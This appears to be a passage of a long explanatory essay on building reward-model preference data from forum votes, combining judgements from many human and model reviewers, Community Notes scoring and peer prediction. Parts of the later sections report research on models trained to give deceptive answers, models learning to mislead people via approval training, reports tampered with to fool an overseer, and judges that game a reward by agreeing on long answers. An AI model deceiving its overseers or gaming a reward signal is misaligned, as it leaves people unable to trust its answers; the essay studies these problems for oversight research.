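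Liang and colleagues also show mathematically that the benefit remains when the outcomes are simulated with the assistant's own world model. In the adapter example, if the model gives the adapter a 30 per cent chance of fitting, a confident "yes" earns an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and training discourages it. But if the model wrongly puts the chance at 90 per cent, the same reply earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and training encourages it. Simulated hindsight therefore discourages claims that the assistant's own model rates as doubtful, but it can't correct an error that is also in the simulator.

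For code, a developer can replace part of the simulation with a real trial, such as running `sed -i` on a Mac, but can't test it on versions of the system that haven't been released.

### What real delayed feedback would need

To learn from real outcomes, a developer would first have to connect each outcome with the reply that led to it. This is fairly easy when someone later reverses a coding agent's change to a project, but much harder when someone copies a command from a chat, alters it and runs it elsewhere. The developer would also need permission to keep the conversation and contact the user again.

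The people who respond may not be typical. Users whose code failed have a reason to come back, and those whose code worked may never think about it again. In Stack Overflow's copying data, 86 per cent of the copies came from visitors who weren't logged in and so left no vote or acceptance, which gives an idea of how many people would stay silent. A developer could reduce this bias by choosing conversations at random, asking for one rating immediately and another a few weeks later, and following up with people who don't reply. The difference between the two ratings would show which kinds of answer look better than they turn out to be.

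Even a few weeks would be too short for some faults. In Zhang and colleagues' larger set of obsolete answers, the first edit after a complaint took an average of 227 days. A developer may have replaced the model by then, but the delayed rating could still help to train its successor if the developer had kept the original question, the reply and the conditions under which it failed.

Some harm never reaches the user. A programmer whose code accepts every certificate may be pleased with it for years while an attacker steals other people's passwords. The programmer's later rating would be as favourable as the first, so the assistant's developer would also need evidence from security reviewers or the people affected.

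## How forum votes became training data

Stack Exchange already has years of judgements on its answers, so developers who want ratings made weeks after a reply don't have to wait for them. Copies of its database are available online, and developers can turn these records into preference pairs without paying anyone to compare answers.

### From a thread to a pair

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, did this at Anthropic. They gave each answer a rating:

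rating = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

The researchers rated an answer −1 if its number of upvotes was negative. They must have meant the answer's score, since upvotes alone can't be negative. For each question, they picked two answers with different ratings and labelled the higher-rated one as better, skipping questions without such a pair. This gave them 5.8 million pairs for training and 59,000 for testing.

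The `overflow:hidden` answer had a score of 376. The base-2 logarithm of 377 is about 8.56, which rounds to 9, and acceptance raises the rating to 10. In a pair with any lower-rated answer, the flawed answer would be labeled the better one. The comment that corrected it had 1,135 upvotes but gets no rating, because the pairs contain only questions and answers.

If the commenter had posted the correction as a separate answer and received the same 1,135 votes, its rating would also have been 10. The two answers would have tied, and the researchers wouldn't have paired them. The logarithm shrinks large differences, so every score from 362 to 723 becomes 9. Acceptance raises the rating about as much as doubling the votes, so the accepted answer would be rated above an unaccepted one with a score of 700.

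Askell and colleagues trained models on these pairs after the models had learned to predict text and before training them on a small set of human judgements. They added 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia. Each Wikipedia pair contained a section before and after somebody reverted suspected vandalism, and they labelled the restored version as better.

The extra stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters learn from fewer judgements, but learning the exact order of the votes seemed to limit the benefit. The researchers got better results when they turned each pair into two simpler ones, which taught the model to label the first answer good and the second bad. After further training on 500 pairs, this version was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the version that had learned the order. The researchers suspect that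 a model has to unlearn part of a ranking when the next task ranks things differently.

Training on comparisons alone also transferred poorly, perhaps because the model picked up trivial signals such as length. Transfer was much better when the model also learned to predict the text of the higher-rated answer. On the `overflow:hidden` thread, the model would then learn to reproduce the flawed advice.

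### Allowing for age and vote counts

Stanford's Human Preferences dataset (2023) uses a simple rule to reduce the advantage of older posts. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities on subjects such as cooking, physics and law, and it keeps a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. An early comment may lead because more people have seen it, but a later one had to overtake it with less time. (One line of the dataset's documentation reverses the rule, but the explanation and the data fields support this version.)

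This rule would work for a late correction posted as an answer, because the pair would show the newer answer beating the older one. But the dataset includes only comments that reply directly to the post, so it omits replies that point out mistakes in other people's comments. It also excludes edited posts and any comments by the person who asked, which removes many clarifications and reports that a suggestion failed.

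According to the documentation, users can see the scores when they vote, so herding remains, and the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. The rule also discards every pair in which the earlier comment is better and therefore scores higher. A later version, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange data and has between 1 million and 10 million entries.

An ordinary preference pair also doesn't record how many more votes the preferred comment received. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives an example from a Reddit thread about cutting the sugar in recipes. One comment, with 101 votes, explained that sugar balances the rich ingredients in a cheesecake. In two others, with 15 and 14 votes, the writers said they used less sugar so they could taste the other flavours. Standard training would treat the 15-vote comment as certainly better than the 14-vote one.

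VPO, short for vote-based preference optimisation, replaces that certainty with an estimated probability that people prefer the first comment:

probability = (v1 + c) / (v1 + v2 + 2c)

Here v1 and v2 are the two vote counts, and c controls how strongly the estimate stays near one half when there are few votes. Cho and colleagues set c to 1, so one vote against none gives a probability of two thirds. Each probability corresponds to a particular gap between the two reward scores, log((v1 + c)/(v2 + c)):

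| Votes | Target in ordinary training | Target in VPO | Reward gap that fits the VPO target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 2.32 |
| 14 to 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 15 to 14 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

No finite gap fits a target of 1, so ordinary training can keep pushing the scores apart.

Cho and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on pairs without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's replies to general instructions before and after preference training. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the later replies won 32.7 per cent of comparisons after ordinary training and 55.4 per cent after vote-based training. With a smaller model, Pythia, the figures were 55.9 and 57.1 per cent, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either. Ordinary training had made Llama worse, and the vote counts seem to have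 helped mainly by preventing that.

The formula treats two comments with 101 and 9 votes as if 110 people had compared them and each had chosen one. But Reddit users vote on each comment separately, and many may have read only one of the two. A large lead can therefore reflect how many people saw a comment as well as how much they liked it.

### Adding what votes leave out

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, also took the size of the vote lead into account. They collected 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, each with at least one pair of answers in which one had 30 per cent more upvotes than the other. They trained their model to give the answer with more votes a reward higher by at least log10 of the ratio between the votes. The required gap is 1 for answers with 200 and 20 votes, and 0.11 for answers with 26 and 20.

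They then added five kinds of pairs to teach things that votes might not:

- **Relevance:** an answer to the question beats an answer to a similar question.
- **Use of evidence:** an AI answer written with relevant sources beats one written without them.
- **Truthfulness:** an AI answer beats a copy in which a model has replaced facts with believable errors.
- **Quality of evidence:** an AI answer based on relevant sources beats one based on irrelevant sources.
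- **Thoroughness:** an AI combination of the two most popular answers beats a less popular answer.

People then chose between AI-written answers to 500 difficult research questions. The model trained on votes alone matched the majority's choice only 38.3 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model trained on all the pairs reached 66.8 per cent, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4. The gap was largest in comparisons between GPT-4 and ChatGPT, where people preferred GPT-4's answer 94 per cent of the time but the votes-only model matched their choice in only 28 per cent of cases.

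Rosset and colleagues attribute this to differences in style between human and AI writing, noise in the votes, and a lack of irrelevant answers in the forum data. The model may have judged forum answers reasonably well, but a reward model for an assistant has to judge AI-written text. The model also had only about 220 million parameters, and later work with much larger models got better results from votes alone.

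### Fifteen million pairs

That later work is Wang, Lin and colleagues' *WorldPM* (2025), a project by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. It examined whether reward models improve steadily with more data and larger models, as language models do.

They began by comparing sources. From each forum they took 800,000 pairs of randomly chosen answers with different scores, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. They counted acceptance as one extra upvote, so the `overflow:hidden` answer would have 377 points and lose to an unaccepted answer with 700. They also tried separate parts of Stack Exchange. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the model picked the reply labelled as better:

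| Training data | Users' choices between AI replies | Replies with known correct answers | RewardBench, a mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| All of Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Stack Overflow only | 63.3 | 63.0 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| Other Stack Exchange sites | 62.7 | 62.0 | 85.7 |

Stack Exchange was the best of the three forums on every test, including those where models trained on one forum predicted votes on another. The subject made very little difference. A model trained only on votes about mathematics predicted people's choices between AI replies as well as one trained on the whole network.

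Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences transfer across subjects. Stanford's documentation seems to contradict this, warning that a model trained on votes about cooking will predict votes about cars poorly. But predicting one community's votes may depend on local tastes that the WorldPM tests don't measure. The base model may also have already learned a lot about what makes an answer good, so comparisons on almost any subject were enough to train it to express this as a score.

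The size of the vote lead also mattered little. Models trained on pairs that differed by one or two votes did about as well overall as models trained on pairs that differed by 11 or more. This weakens the case for weighting pairs by their votes, though Stanford found that keeping only pairs with at least a two-to-one lead improved predictions on most of its cooking data.

### What improved with scale

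The researchers then used all the Stack Exchange pairs they could make, about 15 million, to train models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Many posts were unusable because they had only one reply or all their replies had the same score.

All three models got steadily better at rejecting both replies with planted factual errors and well-written replies that were incomplete or off topic. On six tests with known answers, including code, mathematics and science, the largest model improved on all six, the middle one improved on some but got worse on harder ones, and the smallest improved on none. Nobody had labelled errors in the training data, so large models can evidently learn something about correctness from votes.

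Given more data, the models soon stopped improving or got worse at predicting subjective judgements by trained annotators, GPT-4 and users of a chatbot comparison site. Wang and colleagues suspected that style was partly responsible, since people and AI judges often favour long, heavily formatted replies.

At first, the models relied too much on length. Early in training, a model picked the more popular answer 82 per cent of the time when that answer was longer, but only 57 per cent of the time when it was shorter. The 57 per cent figure rose throughout training, while the 82 per cent figure stayed about the same. Larger models and more data both weakened the link between length and the models' choices. A model that has stopped favouring long replies will disagree more often with judges who still favour them.

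To allow for this, the researchers adjusted the difference between two replies' reward scores:

adjusted difference = α × difference in reward score + β × difference in style

Style here means length and the number of lists, headings and bold passages. They chose the α and β that best fit the judges' labels, which gives every model the same benefit from style. After this adjustment, the largest model beat the middle one on two of the three subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help, so style explains only part of the problem.

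Some of the subjective labels were also wrong. One user asked whether *a* + *c* always divides *b* + *d* when *a* divides *b* and *c* divides *d*. The user chose a reply that gave a false proof that it does. The rejected reply gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The largest forum-trained model scored the false proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76.

Forum training was most useful as a starting point when developers had few human judgements. It raised the largest model's accuracy on one programming test from 70.5 to 78.8 per cent when used with about 7,000 annotated comparisons, but made almost no difference with about 800,000 (82.3 and 82.4 per cent). Alibaba also trained an assistant with a reward model that had started from WorldPM. On the company's internal tests, the assistant's score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 for code and from 60.1 to 62.4 for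 mathematics.

### Is a surprising vote a mistake?

Wang and colleagues first assumed that forum votes contained a lot of noise, so they removed pairs in which an existing reward model preferred the less popular answer. This raised accuracy on the tests with known answers from 57.7 to 62.9 per cent for Quora, but only from 62.1 to 64.1 per cent for Stack Exchange.

The researchers also trained models on the removed pairs alone. These models picked the correct reply only about 36 per cent of the time, so the opposite choice would have been right about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that developers should treat such votes as genuine preferences and let the model find what they have in common with the other votes.

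The experiment doesn't support that conclusion well. If a developer keeps only the votes that contradict a fairly good judge, a model trained on them will learn to contradict the judge, whether the voters had good reasons or voted at random. A better test would have experts check a sample of the removed pairs. For programming answers, they could do some of the checking by running the code.

### Forum votes in 2026

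Researchers still use forum votes, partly to study what preferences contain. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected judgements of 2.8 million texts, including answers from Stack Overflow and its mathematics site. They kept votes, acceptance and bounties (extra points offered for a good answer) as separate labels, whereas both WorldPM and Askell and colleagues had combined votes and acceptance.

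They then tried to predict the labels with automatic checks, with written criteria applied by a language model, and with a model trained directly on the texts and their labels. On the mathematics site, automatic checks related to correctness did barely better than chance. They ranked an answer the asker had accepted above an unaccepted one at most 55 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for individual written criteria. These checks included tests of format and of whether a computer could verify a proof, so they may have missed much of what makes a proof correct.

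When only one answer could be picked per question, the directly trained model found the accepted one 6.7 percentage points more often than the written criteria did. Across the seven fields studied, community votes were harder to explain with written criteria than decisions by editors, judges or other gatekeepers. A developer therefore can't recover all the voters' reasons by asking a language model to describe what popular answers share. The unexplained part may include good judgement that is hard to put into words, but Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have proved this.

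Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, looked at what happens to unpopular answers. They trained models to imitate answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, either weighting all answers to a question equally or giving popular ones more weight. The weights were proportional to exp(λ × s), where *s* is an answer's standardised popularity. If a question has two answers, with *s* values of 1 and −1, setting λ to 1 gives them 88 and 12 per cent of the weight.

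Giving popular answers more weight made the models better than equal weighting did at predicting which answers people preferred, but worse at predicting the full range of answers people write. Favouring unpopular answers or assigning the same weights at random also narrowed the range, so the loss comes from uneven weighting. A narrower range is often desirable in an assistant, since many unpopular answers are wrong, but an unpopular answer may also be the only one that works on an older version of the software.

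Nobody outside the companies knows what share of current preference data comes from forums. Lambert notes that even the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. The published recipes suggest that forums are no longer a main source:

- Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used 82,000 pairs. About 50,000 came from two annotated collections, and the developers supplied the rest, including some that they had generated with language models.
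- *RightDiff* (2026) drew on about 109,000 pairs from public collections, including a general mixture, annotated replies with written reasons, and programs with deliberately inserted bugs.
- *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as often based on the judgements of language models.

A general mixture can contain some forum pairs, so these descriptions don't rule out a small contribution.

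### What the pairs keep and lose

The conversion keeps relative popularity: of two answers to the same question, the model learns which one had more votes. Most of the other information disappears, at different stages:

| Information | What remains in the pairs | Where the loss occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | Nothing in ordinary pairs; VPO and Rosset and colleagues use it | Data preparation |
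| Dates | Stanford uses them to select pairs, but the model doesn't see them | Data preparation |
| Comments and edits | Usually nothing | Data preparation |
| Later reversals | Only the scores on the day of the copy | Data preparation |
| Asker's verdict | An addition to the votes, or nothing | Data preparation |
| Voters' expertise | Nothing | The forum, which doesn't show who voted |
| Reasons for votes | Nothing | The forum, which doesn't ask for them |
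| Disagreement | At most the size of the split | Data preparation; the single score also hides who disagreed |
| Whether either answer is correct | Nothing directly | The pairwise score |
| Which answer suits which reader | Nothing, unless the question or answer says so | The pairwise score |

Developers can avoid many of the losses that occur in data preparation. They could include each answer's date and comments in the text shown to the model. They could also pair the versions of an answer from before and after a correction, as in the comment-edit collections described earlier. With newer copies of the database, they could update pairs whose order had reversed, or build pairs from recent votes only. They could also keep acceptance as a separate label, as Spangher and colleagues did. All of this takes more work, and including comments would add mistaken objections along with sound ones.

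A single score leaves out information that better data preparation can't restore. One of WorldPM's training pairs answers the question of whether every continuous function on the rational numbers can be extended to a continuous function on all real numbers. The answer with 16 upvotes said no and gave a counterexample. The answer with 6 upvotes opened with a misleading "Yes" but gave the exact condition for an extension to exist. The voters had good reason to prefer the first answer, but a reader would benefit from both.

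An ordinary preference pair marks the whole second answer as worse, including its correct condition. VPO would soften this to a 71 per cent chance that people prefer the first answer, still without separating the bad opening from the useful condition. Written criticism could separate them, and so could a combined answer like the ones Rosset and colleagues generated.

The same problem arises with `sed -i`. If most voters use Linux, the Linux command will probably outscore the macOS version, and a reward model trained on those votes may rate it higher whenever a question doesn't name the system. The model can learn to rate the macOS version higher for Mac users, but only if the training data include questions that mention macOS and votes favouring the command that works there.

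## Combining the judgements of many reviewers

A preference pair built from votes gives every voter the same weight and assumes that the larger group is right. This works well when people judge separately and are right more often than not. Suppose five reviewers each decide whether an answer is correct. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are right:

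(10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

If five reviewers vote independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority's accuracy keeps rising towards certainty as more voters join, provided that each votes independently and does better than chance. If each does worse than chance, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. When each of the five reviewers is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 32 per cent of the time. People voting on Java code that accepts every certificate may also do worse than chance.

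Five reviewers who always agree are no better than one, and real groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 15 per cent of questions mislead everybody in the same way, and that mistakes on the rest are independent:

| How the mistakes are related | One reviewer | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 15% of questions mislead everyone | 80% | 85% | 85% |
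| Everyone always agrees | 80% | 80% | 80% |

More reviewers can outvote a mistake only if they don't share it. Forums have an advantage because their readers run the same command on different machines and versions, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. But readers also tend to follow earlier votes, which makes their own votes less independent.

### Models that share mistakes

Developers often ask several language models to judge an answer and take the majority verdict, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In the other, with 349 models,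 the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models. Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds the same pattern. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

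These figures show whether wrong models choose the same wrong answer. For a panel that only approves or rejects, it matters more how often the judges are wrong on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6 effective votes.

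The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. On two similar tests the best judge clearly beat the panel, by 84.2 to 77.7 per cent and by 91.2 to 88.7 per cent. A developer needs some questions with known answers to find out which judge is best. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

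Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Human annotators judged more independently. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per case were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but more accurate models haven't solved the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones made the errors more varied and gave the most accurate majority vote on one test. On another, the weaker models were wrong too often to help, and the three leading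 models did better alone, with 93.3 per cent against 91.5.

Some of these shared errors may come from flaws in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found cases where the models agreed because the question was flawed. When judges are accurate, even a few wrong labels can make their errors look much more correlated. If 3 per cent of a test's labels were wrong, two judges with independent mistakes, each marked 92 per cent accurate, would show an error correlation of about 0.3. That is well below 0.56, so wrong labels at this rate wouldn't explain the whole result, but the true correlation between the best models could be lower than the measured one.

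A developer can make a panel of model judges slightly more accurate by replacing accurate models whose verdicts duplicate those of other accurate models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models provided only about two effective votes on whether an answer was right. They then took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower, but the panels' mistakes became more varied and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

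### Estimating reliability from agreement

If reviewers differ in skill, their votes shouldn't count equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each reviewer's reliability without knowing any correct answers. In a simple form it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as provisionally true.
2. Count how often each reviewer approves the answers that are provisionally correct and rejects those that are provisionally wrong.
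3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle.

Suppose one reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, and that correct and incorrect answers are equally common. The first reviewer approves an answer and the other two reject it. The approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each rejection divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The final odds are 9/2.25 = 4 to 1, an 80 per cent chance that the answer is correct, although most of the reviewers rejected it.

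Separate rates for approving and rejecting also help with lenient reviewers. If someone approves 95 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones, their approval only slightly raises the odds that an answer is correct, while their rejection divides those odds by six.

The method assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out in applying it to model judges. When several reviewers share a misconception, their agreement raises their estimated reliability. A security expert who rejects popular but unsafe code would then be rated unreliable.

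With Kohli's nine models, the method scored 70.7 per cent on the main test, slightly below a plain majority. On the test where it helped most, it raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.5 per cent. Even weighting the models by their measured accuracy added only 0.2 points on the main test. The method can help more where reviewers vary widely in skill and make different mistakes, which probably describes forum users better than leading models. But the insecure Java answers by trusted users suggest that forum users' reliability would need to be estimated separately for each subject.

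### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), lets contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note as helpful or not, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, Facebook's parent company, describes the same requirement for its own notes on its *Community Notes* page.

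At first the feature, then called Birdwatch, selected notes that at least 84 per cent of raters found helpful. One large camp could meet that bar alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced it with a model that predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall average tendency to rate notes helpful.
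- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's own term, which serves as its helpfulness score.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The model infers the viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without being given them in advance. On X, they correspond to the political left and right.

Take two invented notes with 100 ratings each, 90 from camp A and 10 from camp B. Give camp A a viewpoint of 1 and camp B a viewpoint of −1, and let μ and leniency add up to 0.4 for everyone:

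| Note | Helpful in camp A | Helpful in camp B | Helpful overall | Note's viewpoint | Note's own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |

The old rule would have shown both notes. The 2022 version of the new rule required a note to have a term of at least 0.40, so it would have shown only the second.

If camp B had never rated the first note, its popularity in camp A could reflect either quality or viewpoint. Penalties on large values decide between the two, because the model keeps them as small as it can while fitting the ratings. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of the note's own term, but only 0.03 times the square of its viewpoint. A viewpoint of 0.5 and a note term of 0.1, the same values as before, explain the remaining 0.6 with the smallest total penalty. A note therefore gets little credit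 for support from one side, even if the other side hasn't objected.

In a survey experiment, people who saw notes chosen this way were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old rule reduced agreement by 22 per cent. The new rule also raised perceived helpfulness by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats.

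Some technical disputes divide raters into camps. Linux users would rate a bare `sed -i` answer helpful and Mac users wouldn't, and with enough ratings the model could learn this division as it learns a political one. The bare command would get a low term of its own, and an answer that covered both systems would get a high one. The method might therefore reward answerers for stating the conditions under which their answers work, but it would also hold back the bare command from Linux users, for whom it works well.

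The method works less well for security questions. The model treats the few reviewers who understand the risk of accepting every certificate like any other small group. Their objections might stop the unsafe code from scoring highly, but their safer version wouldn't score highly either if most readers found it needlessly complicated. Programmers also divide by language, version and experience, so a single left-to-right scale wouldn't describe them, and each added dimension requires more ratings. The evidence for the method comes from social media, and only a forum's operator could test it on real votes, because the public records don't show who cast them.

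Cross-camp agreement is harder to fake than a large majority, but a group could still try. Some of its accounts could build a history of rating like one camp and some like the other, then all approve the same note. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that every rater has equal influence once the model has allowed for ideology. They propose weighting raters by quality to make manipulation harder.

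The 2022 system dropped raters whose early ratings matched a note's provisional status less than 66 per cent of the time. This helps against careless or malicious raters but also excludes anyone who is often right when the others are wrong.

### Rewarding reviewers for informative reports

Both methods depend on reviewers honestly reporting what they found. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, is designed to give reviewers an incentive to be honest when nobody can check the answer. It rewards a reviewer whose report helps to predict what another reviewer will say.

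A recent version, used by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, calculates the reward as:

score = log P(other's report, given yours) − log P(other's report)

Suppose that half of all answers work and that two reviewers each test them correctly 80 per cent of the time. Before hearing from you, a scorer expects the other reviewer to say "works" half the time. If you honestly say "works", that rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. With natural logarithms, the average scores are:

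| What the reviewers do | Your average score |
|---|---|
| Both report what they found | 0.07 |
| You report the opposite, the other is honest | −0.21 |
| Everyone says "works" every time, and the scorer knows it | 0 |
| Both approve the longer half of the answers without testing, and the scorer knows only that they always match | 0.69 |

The third row addresses a weakness in the 2005 method. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that honesty is only one of several stable outcomes under that method, and that uninformative outcomes can earn reviewers at least as many points. If reviewers are scored only on predicting each other's reports, they can all agree to say "works" and get the maximum score. Subtracting the second logarithm removes that advantage, because a report that everybody expected gives the scorer no new information.

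The last row is a bigger problem for language models. Two judges that both favour long answers would predict each other's judgements very well, and would receive a far higher reward than two judges that ran the code.

Qiu and colleagues used the method to score models' answers rather than reviews. A small "expert" model, with only 135 million parameters, measured how much one model's answer helped it predict another's. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, without using any correct ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy. The same training did worse when an ordinary model judge with 7 billion parameters scored the answers.

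Small experts were often better at this than large ones. The researchers think this is because a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the answer it receives, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more. Results were similar for a model from Wen and colleagues' study that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human approval.

The method didn't replace a capable judge, though. For individual answers, the best correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 for peer prediction, using an expert with half a billion parameters, and 0.24 for direct judgement by a model with 7 billion. When the researchers averaged over subjects, peer prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). In one test with four participants, deceptive answers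 scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive, although the method was more resistant to deception with a smaller expert.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) takes a related approach that needs no access to a model's internal probabilities, so developers can use it with closed models. It also studies participants who tamper with their reports to fool the overseer.

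Under either version of peer prediction, a reviewer can still score well with a sincere mistake. The theory counts a report as honest if it matches what the reviewer believes, and a misconception that most models share predicts the next model's report very well. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to catching deception than to finding errors that all the reviewers make.

### Notes written by models and rated by people

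Community Notes is now a large live trial of people judging what models write. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting both people and models write notes but only people rate them. The models would then be trained on those ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft. The system would use these predictions to estimate the note's own term, i_n, and train the writing model to raise it.

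This reward keeps some of the information about disagreement that an ordinary preference pair discards, because a draft that one camp likes and the other dislikes scores poorly. But it still measures approval, and the researchers warn that models could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, settle into one bland style, discourage human writers, and produce more notes than volunteers can rate.

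X opened note-writing to AI systems in September 2025. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer from November to January, built from existing models without any training on community feedback. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same group of posts. On average, left-wing, centrist and right-wing raters all rated the AI notes more favourably, by about 10 percentage points among centrists.

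Yet only 13.1 per cent of the AI notes qualified for public display, compared with 18.0 per cent of the human ones. The AI writer had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Critical raters were more likely to mark the AI notes as unnecessary, often because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

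*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own AI writer, which includes a version of the Grok model trained on what raters had found helpful. Other models in the system choose which posts to address, filter the drafts, and delete notes that seem likely to fail. In June 2026 the system wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that raters approved for display, while using 22 per cent of the ratings. The daily number of approved notes from all writers has risen by 86 per cent since AI writers joined.

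These results show that model-written notes can win approval on a large scale. They don't show how much the training contributed, because the selection of posts, the filters and the system's speed also helped. They don't measure accuracy either. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97 per cent of the notes it examined about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study predates AI writers and their training on raters' approval.

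The deletion step saves volunteers' time, but it can remove a note after as few as three ratings. A correct note on a difficult subject could disappear before anyone who understands the subject has seen it. On Stack Overflow, the late correction to the `overflow:hidden` answer stayed up long enough for readers to find it.

### Using scarce experts

There are too few expert reviewers to check everything, but even a small set of expert-checked answers makes all of these methods safer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a set to measure the judges' accuracy, find their shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. When they tried this on eight collections of factual claims, the procedure selected a plain majority vote every time. Most of the benefit may therefore come from knowing how far to trust a panel, rather than from complex ways of weighting its votes.

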